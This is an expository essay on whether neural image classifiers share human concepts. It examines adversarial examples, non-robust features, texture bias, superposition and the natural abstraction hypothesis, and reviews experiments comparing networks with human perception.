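# Non-robust features, texture bias and shortcuts as evidence against humanlike concepts in neural networks

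## What sharing a concept means and the argument from alien features

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "school bus", to a picture. The best-known classifiers are artificial neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following written rules. They label ordinary photographs much as people do, but may label altered ones differently. Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can lead a network to label a photograph of a cat "dog", even though it labelled the original "cat". Firestone (2020) reports in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that when a cat's outline is filled with the texture of elephant skin, people still see a cat, while many networks label the picture "elephant". Researchers disagree about what such results show. One interpretation is that the network never had the concept *cat*,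 only an alien substitute that happens to pick out the same photographs. Weaker interpretations hold that it had the concept, or part of it, and that the altered picture exposed some other kind of limit.

A network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a score for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. During training, an algorithm compares the scores for each labelled picture with the correct label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After the algorithm has gone through a large collection of photographs many times, engineers test the network on pictures they held back.

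This procedure does not specify how to recognize a cat. Ears, outline, fur and the sofa behind the animal all predict the label to some extent, and using any of them lowers the error. Each is a *feature*, meaning something in the input, or a function computed from it, that a network can use to make its decision. A *perturbation* is a small change to the input. Researchers usually cap its size with a perturbation budget, for example 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel value. When they use optimization to find a perturbation that makes the network misclassify a picture, they call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. The elephant-skin cat, by contrast, is visibly altered, and it breaks a link between skin and animal that held throughout the training photographs. It is therefore a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets later.

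### Five senses of sharing a concept

A concept, in a loose working sense, is whatever lets a system sort cases, including new ones, and draw inferences from the sorting. Two systems can share a concept in some respects but not others.

The least demanding is *agreement on ordinary cases*. The cat classifier passes, since its test score measures this agreement. *Agreement on all possible cases* covers every picture anyone could construct, so the classifier fails if it mislabels a single cat with elephant skin. People also fail this test with one another. Firestone cites the photograph of a dress that looks black and blue to some viewers and white and gold to others, though their brains need not differ in any deep way.

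*Using the same features* means basing the answer on the same properties of the picture. A network that recognizes cats by their fur and a person who recognizes them by their outline will agree on nearly every photograph, because cat fur and cat outlines occur together. Conversely, a network might use outlines, as people do, and still miss a cat in a blurred picture because it extracts outlines badly.

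*Drawing the same inferences* means reaching the same further conclusions about something once it has been labelled. Someone who thinks an animal is a cat also expects it to have a heart, to have been a kitten and perhaps to scratch. A plain classifier only outputs scores, so it does not meet this criterion even if it labels every photograph correctly. A person blind from birth, by contrast, can know a great deal about cats but cannot sort photographs of them.

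Finally, two systems can have *the same internal similarity structure*. Every picture produces a pattern of activity in a network's layers, and researchers can test whether the patterns for cats lie closer to those for dogs than to those for trucks, as they do in people's similarity judgments. A network misled by the elephant skin might well pass this test on ordinary photographs. These measurements need care, though. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes how a team there re-examined the claim that capable models converge on one shared representation, because the team doubted what the similarity scores behind the claim meant.

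### The argument, premise by premise

The case for alien concepts runs as follows.

1. Networks match people on ordinary inputs.
2. They diverge from people on controlled probes, such as faint perturbations and swapped textures.
3. The divergence reveals what the networks tracked all along, on ordinary inputs too.
4. What a system tracks fixes its concept.
5. So the networks' concepts are not ours.

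Reasoning like this underlies the claim, which Firestone quotes from the literature, that adversarial examples suggest "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines".

Accuracy on held-out photographs supports the first premise, which few people dispute. The second premise is as much about people as about networks, so it needs experiments that give both the same test. A poor test of the people can undermine it.

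The third premise is a causal claim about how the network handled the *unaltered* photograph, and a probe alone cannot establish it. The cat with elephant skin sets shape against texture, two cues that never conflicted in training. The answer "elephant" shows that texture wins when they conflict, but the network could still have used both cues on every ordinary picture it labelled. Better evidence comes from removing or isolating a feature to see whether accuracy on ordinary pictures holds up, or from looking inside the network for information about shape that it did not use in its answer.

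The fourth premise is a claim in the philosophy of mind, and no experiment on networks can settle it. The conclusion is also ambiguous because "share" has two senses. It is false if sharing a concept means agreeing on ordinary cases, and it follows from the second premise alone if sharing means agreeing on all possible cases.

### Competence and performance

Inferring what a network knows from what it does is a version of an old problem in cognitive science. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a system's underlying knowledge, from *performance*, what the system does under given conditions. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English can't follow Mandarin because they don't know the language. Developmental psychologists used this distinction to design experiments. Babies drop their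 toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but in experiments they stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. This showed that they expected objects to need support, even though their clumsy handling of toys had hidden it.

Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines, and proposes three ways to achieve it. First, experimenters can give the machine human limits, for instance by passing its images through a model of the retina before testing whether a perturbation still works. Second, they can give people the machine's limits, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier restricted to such a list cannot output "a cat with elephant skin", though "cat" may be its second choice. Two visitors to Michelangelo's *David* may likewise say "man" and "marble" without seeing it differently. Third, experimenters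 can fit the task to each party. Ullman and colleagues had found that people recognize an object in a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply, while the accuracy of networks declined gradually. They inferred a fundamental difference, but they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose crops by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply.

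Tests of people can also miss abilities they have. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, played listeners synthetic commands that a speech-recognition system accepts as valid but that nobody in an earlier study could transcribe. Their listeners could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards, complete familiar phrases begun in them, and solve simple sums. The human standard may also be set too high. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring a machine or an animal against an inflated view of what people can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to disputes about what language models can do.

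Networks sometimes differ from people even on a fair test. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple line drawings of abstract relations. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. People need about six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers whether eyesight, available labels or a task tailored to people made the comparison unfair to the networks, and finds that none of them did. The result applies to the feedforward networks of that period, in which information passes once from input to output, and not to every later design.

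The distinction is less secure when networks are retrained. Firestone counts it in the networks' favour that versions trained on pictures with scrambled textures do call the elephant-skin cat a cat. But those versions have different weights, so their success shows what the design can learn and leaves open whether the original network had any grasp of shape that it failed to use.

### Whether tracking fixes content

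Suppose the evidence did show that a network went by skin texture all along. The fourth premise implies that its label "elephant" would then mean *elephant skin*. The premise thus resembles a simple causal theory of content, on which an internal state is about whatever regularly causes it. Such theories face the disjunction problem. Dogs cause the thought "dog", but so does a fox seen from far away. If causes fix content, the thought means *dog or distant fox*, and a person who thinks "dog" on seeing the fox has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, the network that answers "elephant" has correctly reported elephant skin.

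This is a problem for anyone who cites the answer as an error. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), one speaker holds that the capacity to get things wrong seems essential to real mental content and that correlation does not seem to capture this capacity. The philosopher Marco Facchin similarly argues that the mathematical function a network computes cannot by itself explain why its answers to adversarial examples are *mis*classifications. A defender of the premise can reply that the error exists only relative to the labels the engineers wanted. But then the network has no mistaken beliefs about cats, and the claim that it has a rival concept of them becomes harder to state.

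Jerry Fodor proposed a solution in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the Asymmetric Dependency Theory. On this theory, the thought "dog" is about dogs even if foxes sometimes trigger it, since foxes trigger it only because dogs do, and dogs would trigger it even if foxes never had. This test gives no clear answer for a classifier that relies on texture. Cats with elephant skin trigger "elephant" only because real elephants had that skin in the training set, which favours reading the label as *elephant*. But in the trained network, removing the response to the skin would also remove the response to real elephants, which favours reading it as *skin*.

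There is also the distality problem of whether a state is about the distant object or a nearer link in the causal chain, such as the image on the retina. For an image classifier, the causal chain runs from the elephant through its skin to the pixel values, and the label correlates with all three. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine 8 basic probabilistic theories of content and 240 hybrids. They call solving both problems with one theory "the hard problem".

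The fourth premise therefore makes a stronger philosophical claim than the experiments can support. For most practical purposes, it would be enough to claim that the features a system relies on limit which *new* cases it will sort as people do. This weaker premise needs no theory of content, and experiments can test it. It supports a correspondingly weaker conclusion, about where the system will sort cases differently from people.

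### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The dispute has become important in AI safety because of a proposal about why different minds should share concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, suggests that many different learning systems, including people, converge on the same useful summaries of the world. For example, a gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. McDougall, in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than the system's full description. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these small summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide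 variety of learning systems will come to use them. If all three hold, people could specify what they want from an AI using concepts it already has, at least for things like trees and cars. Whether human values are natural in this sense is far more contested.

The hypothesis concerns internal structure, so matching answers would not prove it. As Wentworth points out, two systems could arrive at identical predictions quite differently. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when a system can still be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Both variables must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the hidden variable, so it accounts for everything they have in common. Alice can guarantee that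 her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone.

The "only if" half has a short proof. Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, because each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each of them if it is to be a function of any variable Bob might choose. Temperature meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the fine details of one chunk provide no information about those of another. The theorem also has an approximate version, in which redundancy requires only that the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about the hidden variable Λ that remains after observing Xᵢ, be below some small ε.

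These conditions do not automatically favour the features people use. If you cut a photograph of an elephant into small patches, almost any patch shows the skin, but none shows the whole outline. With the patches as the observables, texture comes closer to redundancy than shape does.

How much the findings about vision count against the hypothesis depends on how strong a version is meant. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, John Maxwell distinguished a *unique* abstraction hypothesis from a *useful* one. On the unique version, people and machines arrive at the same set of abstractions. On the useful version, there are many good summaries, but few enough that a machine that learns a wide range of them will probably learn ours too. Differences between human cultures already cast doubt on the unique version. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by tracking a reference island, sometimes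 an imaginary one, against the stars. They find modern bird's-eye charts extremely hard to follow, and Western anthropologists had as much trouble with the navigators' methods.

Wentworth replies that the space of abstractions is roughly discrete. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but there is no almost-snow concept, arbitrarily close to ours, that they could have instead. A classifier that relies on texture is consistent with this view, since texture is a different but valid abstraction. Adversarial examples are harder to reconcile with it. A network whose concept of *cat* matches ours on unaltered photographs but differs after an imperceptible change looks very much like the near-copy that discreteness rules out.

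*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion from the same behaviour. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast, but that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which lack one, evolved a different shape. Concepts may likewise converge when systems share both pressures and equipment, and diverge when either changes. Most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits this weaker view equally well.

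### The valley of confused abstractions

Those who favour natural abstractions can also reply that the networks in these experiments were not good enough. The idea goes back to a graph by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, which Hubinger (2019) describes in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper up to about human level, after which they stay crisp but become "quite alien". The dip in interpretability between the simplest models and human-level ones is the valley of confused abstractions, and McDougall takes any recovery after it as some support for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

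If image classifiers of the 2010s were in the valley, better ones should rely less on surface texture, fewer invisible patterns should make them misclassify images, and their remaining mistakes should look more like human ones. Another version of the reply attributes the divergence from human vision to training on still photographs, since people learn to see in a moving, three-dimensional world. If that is right, models trained on video should rely more on shape. Divergence that persisted or grew as models approached human ability would count against the reply. Success that came only from building in human constraints would also count against it, though less directly.

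The graph is weak evidence because it plots how easily researchers can understand a model, not how closely the model's concepts match ours. In the thread *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah asked people not to take it too seriously because it came from a talk in about 2017 and expressed a vague intuition. Olah did report an informal trend in which a network for handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one, while the larger photograph classifiers AlexNet and InceptionV1 are progressively clearer. But weak concepts are only one possible reason a model is hard to understand. Small models may have overfitted, learning accidents of their training data, or they may pack more features into their neurons than the neurons can hold separately, which researchers call superposition. Another participant replied with a paper whose title states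 that scale alone does not improve interpretability in vision models.

The curve may also have a different shape outside vision. In an exchange quoted there, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, observed that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, while single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

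## Non-robust features: predictive patterns people cannot see

The third premise of the argument for alien concepts is that a network's mistakes on altered pictures reveal what it tracks on ordinary ones. To test this, researchers had to separate the suspect patterns from everything else in a picture. They did this for adversarial examples more than five years after discovering them, and they still disagree about what the patterns are.

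### Discovery and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing. Take a picture x with n pixel values between 0 and 1, a network f that assigns it a label, and a wrong label l. They looked for the change r that

minimizes ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

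where ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it, and they found a barely visible change for every picture they tried. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of the network's answers were still correct. The altered digits also misled other networks between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair, and some misled networks trained on entirely separate data. This success against a second model is called *transfer*.

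Later work usually fixes a budget instead of looking for the smallest change. In the definition that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use, x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example for x if

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

In the targeted version, the second condition is f(x′) = t for a chosen label t. The subscript p specifies how size is measured. With p = ∞, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. The definition assumes that ε is small enough for a person to give x and x′ the same label. The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, reduces δ to size ε if it has grown larger, and repeats.

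*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation based only on arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·a·n, where a is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The score can therefore change a lot in a large image even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, such changes raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks were vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. They also concluded that successful classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

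The explanation assumes that a network behaves linearly between a picture and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two pictures lie in different linear regions, and that the network's output bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. Later accounts keep the point that small changes add up, but that point doesn't explain why the weights point where they do or why separately trained networks share the weakness.

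### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the weights point there because the patterns really do predict the label. They write each feature as a function φ from pictures to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and averages E taken over the data:

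- A feature is *useful* if E[y·φ(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, meaning that it correlates with the correct label.
- It is *robustly useful* if E[min y·φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all changes δ within the budget. It still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to every picture.
- It is a *useful, non-robust feature* if it is useful but the second average is not at or above any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

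Suppose a classifier has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1) on a brightness scale of 255 levels. A facial marking is on average 60 levels brighter than mid-grey in cats and 60 darker in dogs, with a standard deviation of 30. Each of 10,000 other pixels is on average one level brighter than mid-grey in cats and one darker in dogs, with a standard deviation of 20. Classifying by any one of these pixels is right only 52% of the time. But if their noise is independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel in a cat image by up to 2 levels.

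| | Visible marking | Average of 10,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Typical value for a cat | +60 | +1 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 97.7% | over 99.9999% |
| Usefulness, E[y·φ(x)] | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.86 | −0.98 |
| Points for "cat" before the change | 4.0 | 25 |
| Points for "cat" after the change | 3.9 | −25 |

The points weight each cue by its mean divided by its variance, which is the most accurate way to combine the cues when the noise is normally distributed. The unaltered cat scores 29 points. After the attack it scores about −21, so the classifier answers "dog" even though the marking has hardly changed. The classifier still used the marking, but the faint pixels outweighed it. Training for accuracy alone does not discourage this, since the faint pixels predict the label better than the marking does.

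Ilyas and colleagues also prove that when the images in each class are normally distributed, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier in effect measures a change against the natural spread within a class, whereas the limit on the attacker is set in raw brightness. In the example, a change of 2 levels is ten standard deviations for the pixel average but only a fifteenth of one for the marking. A person who calls the change "small" is judging it by raw brightness. The patterns count as fragile only by a standard of similarity that people chose, which is why Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon.

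### Training on images that look mislabeled

To test the proposal on real photographs, they built training sets that isolated each kind of feature. For the "robust" set, they used a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained to label adversarial examples correctly, and so had to avoid easily reversed patterns. For each training picture x, they recorded the activity in the network's last layer before the scores. They then took an unrelated picture, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity, and gave it the label of x. Since the starting picture had no connection with that label, only features that the robust network used should now predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

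Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training on the robust set, a new network correctly classified 84.5% of unaltered test pictures and 42.2% under attack with a budget of 3/255. A network trained on the control set got 81.5% and 3.4%. Changing the data alone can therefore make a network more robust, but it gave little protection at a budget of 8/255, where the robust-set network was right 2.0% of the time and an adversarially trained network 61.6%.

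In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of class y, chose a target label t, and altered the picture within a small limit until an ordinary network classified it as t. They labeled the altered picture t, so a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

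They chose the targets in two ways. With *random* targets, a dog could receive any label, so its visible appearance should not help predict the label. With *fixed* targets, every dog got the same new label, such as "cat", and each other class had its own replacement. Visible appearance then predicts the training label, but a network that learns to call dog shapes "cat" will be wrong about every ordinary dog in the test. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad animal classes. The test accuracies were:

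| Training set | What visible features predict in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | The correct label | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | Almost nothing | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | A label that is wrong in the test | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The cats and dogs above show how this can happen. If we darken every cat by 2 levels and label it "dog", then brighten every dog and label it "cat", the pixel average goes with the new labels as it does with the true labels in unaltered pictures, but the marking goes with the opposite label. A network trained on these pictures learns both associations. For an unaltered cat, the pixel average contributes 25 points for "cat" and the marking only 3.9 for "dog", so the network answers correctly by using a pattern no person would notice.

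The choice between random and fixed targets matters because an attack can also slightly strengthen visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test after training on the random-target set, so some of that set's success comes from faint traces of visible features. After training on the fixed-target set, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The 43.7% result from the fixed-target set is therefore more secure, although it is lower.

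Non-robust features also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same predictive patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns for one network will reverse them for others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that had learned most from the set.

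These results strengthen the third premise, because they show that the patterns behind adversarial examples are present in unaltered photographs and help to classify them. They do not show that an ordinary network relies on such patterns instead of visible ones. A network trained on the robust set, which lacks most of the fragile patterns, still reaches 84.5% accuracy, so either kind of feature can support fairly accurate classification on its own. The weight a network gives each kind also varies with the attack. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the fixed-target experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel, and the network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the label suggested by visible appearance 40.4% of the time. With a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%.

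### Fragments of visible features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish two kinds of non-robust feature. One responds to accidents of the dataset that are unrelated to the animal pictured. The other responds to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which are highly predictive but easy to alter. When a network relies on whiskers, it is using recognizable evidence of a cat, even though the perturbation that exploits this looks like noise.

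To tell the two apart, they trained networks on altered, relabelled pictures, where only non-robust features should help. They then tested the networks on robust versions of the test pictures, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, a network trained with random targets scored 21% to 23%, and one trained with fixed targets, as a control for Goh's leakage, scored 11% to 14%. On the nine animal classes, where chance is about 11%, the control did better, scoring 22% to 24%.

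The overlap on CIFAR-10 is therefore real but modest, and it depends on how free the robust test pictures are of non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues later found that networks trained on a robust set go back to using non-robust features, which suggests that the procedure leaves some in. These could explain part of the above-chance scores. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives more direct evidence by averaging the perturbations that several networks produce for the same picture. Each perturbation alone looks like noise, but the average can show a recognizable shape, in one case a frog.

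This is consistent with the second and third premises, since the networks still differ from people and still use fragile evidence, but it counts against the word "alien" in the conclusion. A system that recognizes cats partly by tiny traces of whiskers differs from a person in how small a trace it accepts and how much weight it gives that trace, but both respond to whiskers. How much people register such patterns is a separate question.

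### Features that depend on the training objective

All the networks so far learned from labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They built robust and non-robust versions of two datasets and trained networks on them with four objectives. One was ordinary labelling, and the other three, which use no labels, were matching altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches (masked image modelling), and removing added noise (diffusion). For each network, they then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, and divided its accuracy by that of a probe for a network trained on natural pictures.

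On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, they were 0.672 and 0.134, although non-robust features still reached 0.645 under ordinary labelling. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training objectives, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training than real features of the pictures.

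But the low ratios have a less dramatic explanation. Each picture in the non-robust set looks like one thing and carries the label of another. Training without labels favors representing what the picture visibly shows, and nothing in that training favors preserving a faint pattern that matters only for the label. A network trained this way would probably do badly on this test even if the faint pattern were a real regularity in natural photographs. The poor transfer between objectives is harder to explain this way, because it concerns networks trained on natural pictures.

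That finding limits the third premise to networks trained in a particular way. Label-trained classifiers are a poor guide to what networks in general track. The finding also fits the view that concepts converge when systems share both pressures and equipment, since a change of pressure was enough to make networks of the same design diverge. If a concept must support further inferences, features that help with labelling and little else are weak candidates for concepts.

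### Bugs in one set of weights

Some adversarial examples don't seem to involve a predictive pattern. Nakkiran deliberately made such examples by requiring each altered picture to mislead the target network while ten separately trained copies still labeled it correctly. This attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, about as often as the standard one, but its examples misled a new network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard ones. A network trained on a fixed-target set built from these examples correctly labeled only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures, so the perturbations evidently contained nothing it could use to recognize real cats or dogs.

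Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature, because every data distribution has such features under it. For any robust feature, there is a fragile function that gives the same values on all the actual data. In a toy task with no fragile patterns under any reasonable definition, a network had to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The trained network learned a convoluted function that fit the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse almost all its answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed predictive features were the only cause of adversarial examples, and that the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer supports the link they had drawn between transfer and shared features.

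In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues measured how common *adversarial bugs*, flaws peculiar to one set of weights, are in ordinary attacks. They attacked one network and tested the altered pictures on four copies trained from different random starting points. They measured how far the copies' average output moved between the original picture and the altered one, then divided by the typical distance between real pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies also respond as if the picture had changed class, while a value near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the attack has found a bug.

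With a budget of 1/255, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.10. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are also less stable. After random crops, small rotations and colour changes, 86% of deliberately constructed bugs went back to their original label, while 95% of standard adversarial examples kept their false one. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the error low even when the weights shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%, but did not increase the size of the change needed to manipulate shared features.

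An adversarial bug doesn't support the third premise, because it isn't evidence of what the network was using on ordinary pictures. This matters most for the smallest perturbations, which people also find the most striking. At 8/255, a common limit on perturbation size in this research, almost every successful attack also affected the retrained copies. However, this measure treats whatever the copies share as a feature of the data, even though networks of the same design could also share a flaw in how they store what they learn.

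### Superposition

Superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, would be a flaw of this kind. Suppose a layer represents each feature i as a direction vᵢ, and a picture contains that feature with strength aᵢ. The layer's total activity is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

If the feature directions are at right angles, the reading for each feature is exact because the others add nothing to it. With more features than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, so other features interfere with the reading. This interference is small in ordinary pictures because they contain few features at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and a perturbation activates each by 0.05, the reading for "cat" rises by 0.5 even though the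 perturbation adds nothing that looks like a cat.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in very small networks, but made no firm claim about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) made a stronger case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* by varying both superposition and robustness. In toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, conditions that increased superposition also increased vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could vary only robustness, and they estimated superposition indirectly from how well a second network could separate the activity into features. The second network did this better for more robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition.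 Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean pictures in the last group of layers, as interference between features would predict.

Stevinson and colleagues calculated what attacks that exploit interference should look like, then tested the prediction in an artificial task where they knew every feature. The attacks found by gradient descent matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and each network arranged its features in its own way, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data led all the networks to nearly the same arrangement. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks share a geometry, even when the pictures contain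 no fragile pattern.

The effect is weaker in image classifiers of ordinary width. Stevinson and colleagues measured how closely an attack's side effects on other classes matched those predicted from interference. The correlation was 0.89 when ten classes were squeezed into 2 dimensions, but 0.16 with 10 dimensions. In networks with no deliberate bottleneck, heavy weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 because it made the networks use fewer of their dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

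An explanation based on superposition also has to account for the networks that learned from pictures with the wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are themselves useful, so a new network can learn something real from them. They did not test this. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, that the patterns also occur in ordinary pictures of cats, is simpler and more direct.

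If superposition is a major cause, the third premise does not follow from the second. A network could detect ears, whiskers and outlines in every ordinary photograph and still misclassify a perturbed one because its internal directions overlap. Its failure would then resemble a limit on performance more than a missing concept. Nobody has yet been able to vary superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier, so how much it contributes to such errors there is unknown.

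## Whether people are sensitive to adversarial patterns, and whether such patterns are errors

Many researchers assumed that people give an adversarial example its original label and don't respond to the perturbation at all, which makes the gap between networks and people look absolute. They also tended to assume that a network makes a mistake when it responds to something people miss, which makes the gap look like a defect in the network.

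Asking people what they see is a weak test of the first assumption, because people often know more than they can report. Lepori and Firestone mention people who cannot say how a ball will travel when it leaves a swinging pendulum, but who put a cup in the right place to catch it. A faint pattern might likewise influence a person's choice without changing the label they would freely give.

### Brief glimpses

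Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for such an influence by making the task hard. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of black-and-white noise, and asked which of two things each picture showed, such as a cat or a dog. They designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network a first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. Changes of this size are visible, but people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label.

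People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but any noise might cause mistakes by hiding part of the object. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version contains the same noise but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the aligned version than with the flipped one, though the difference was only marginal for spiders and snakes, while it was clear for pets and vegetables. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an airplane with a perturbation towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance, which general damage to the picture cannot explain.

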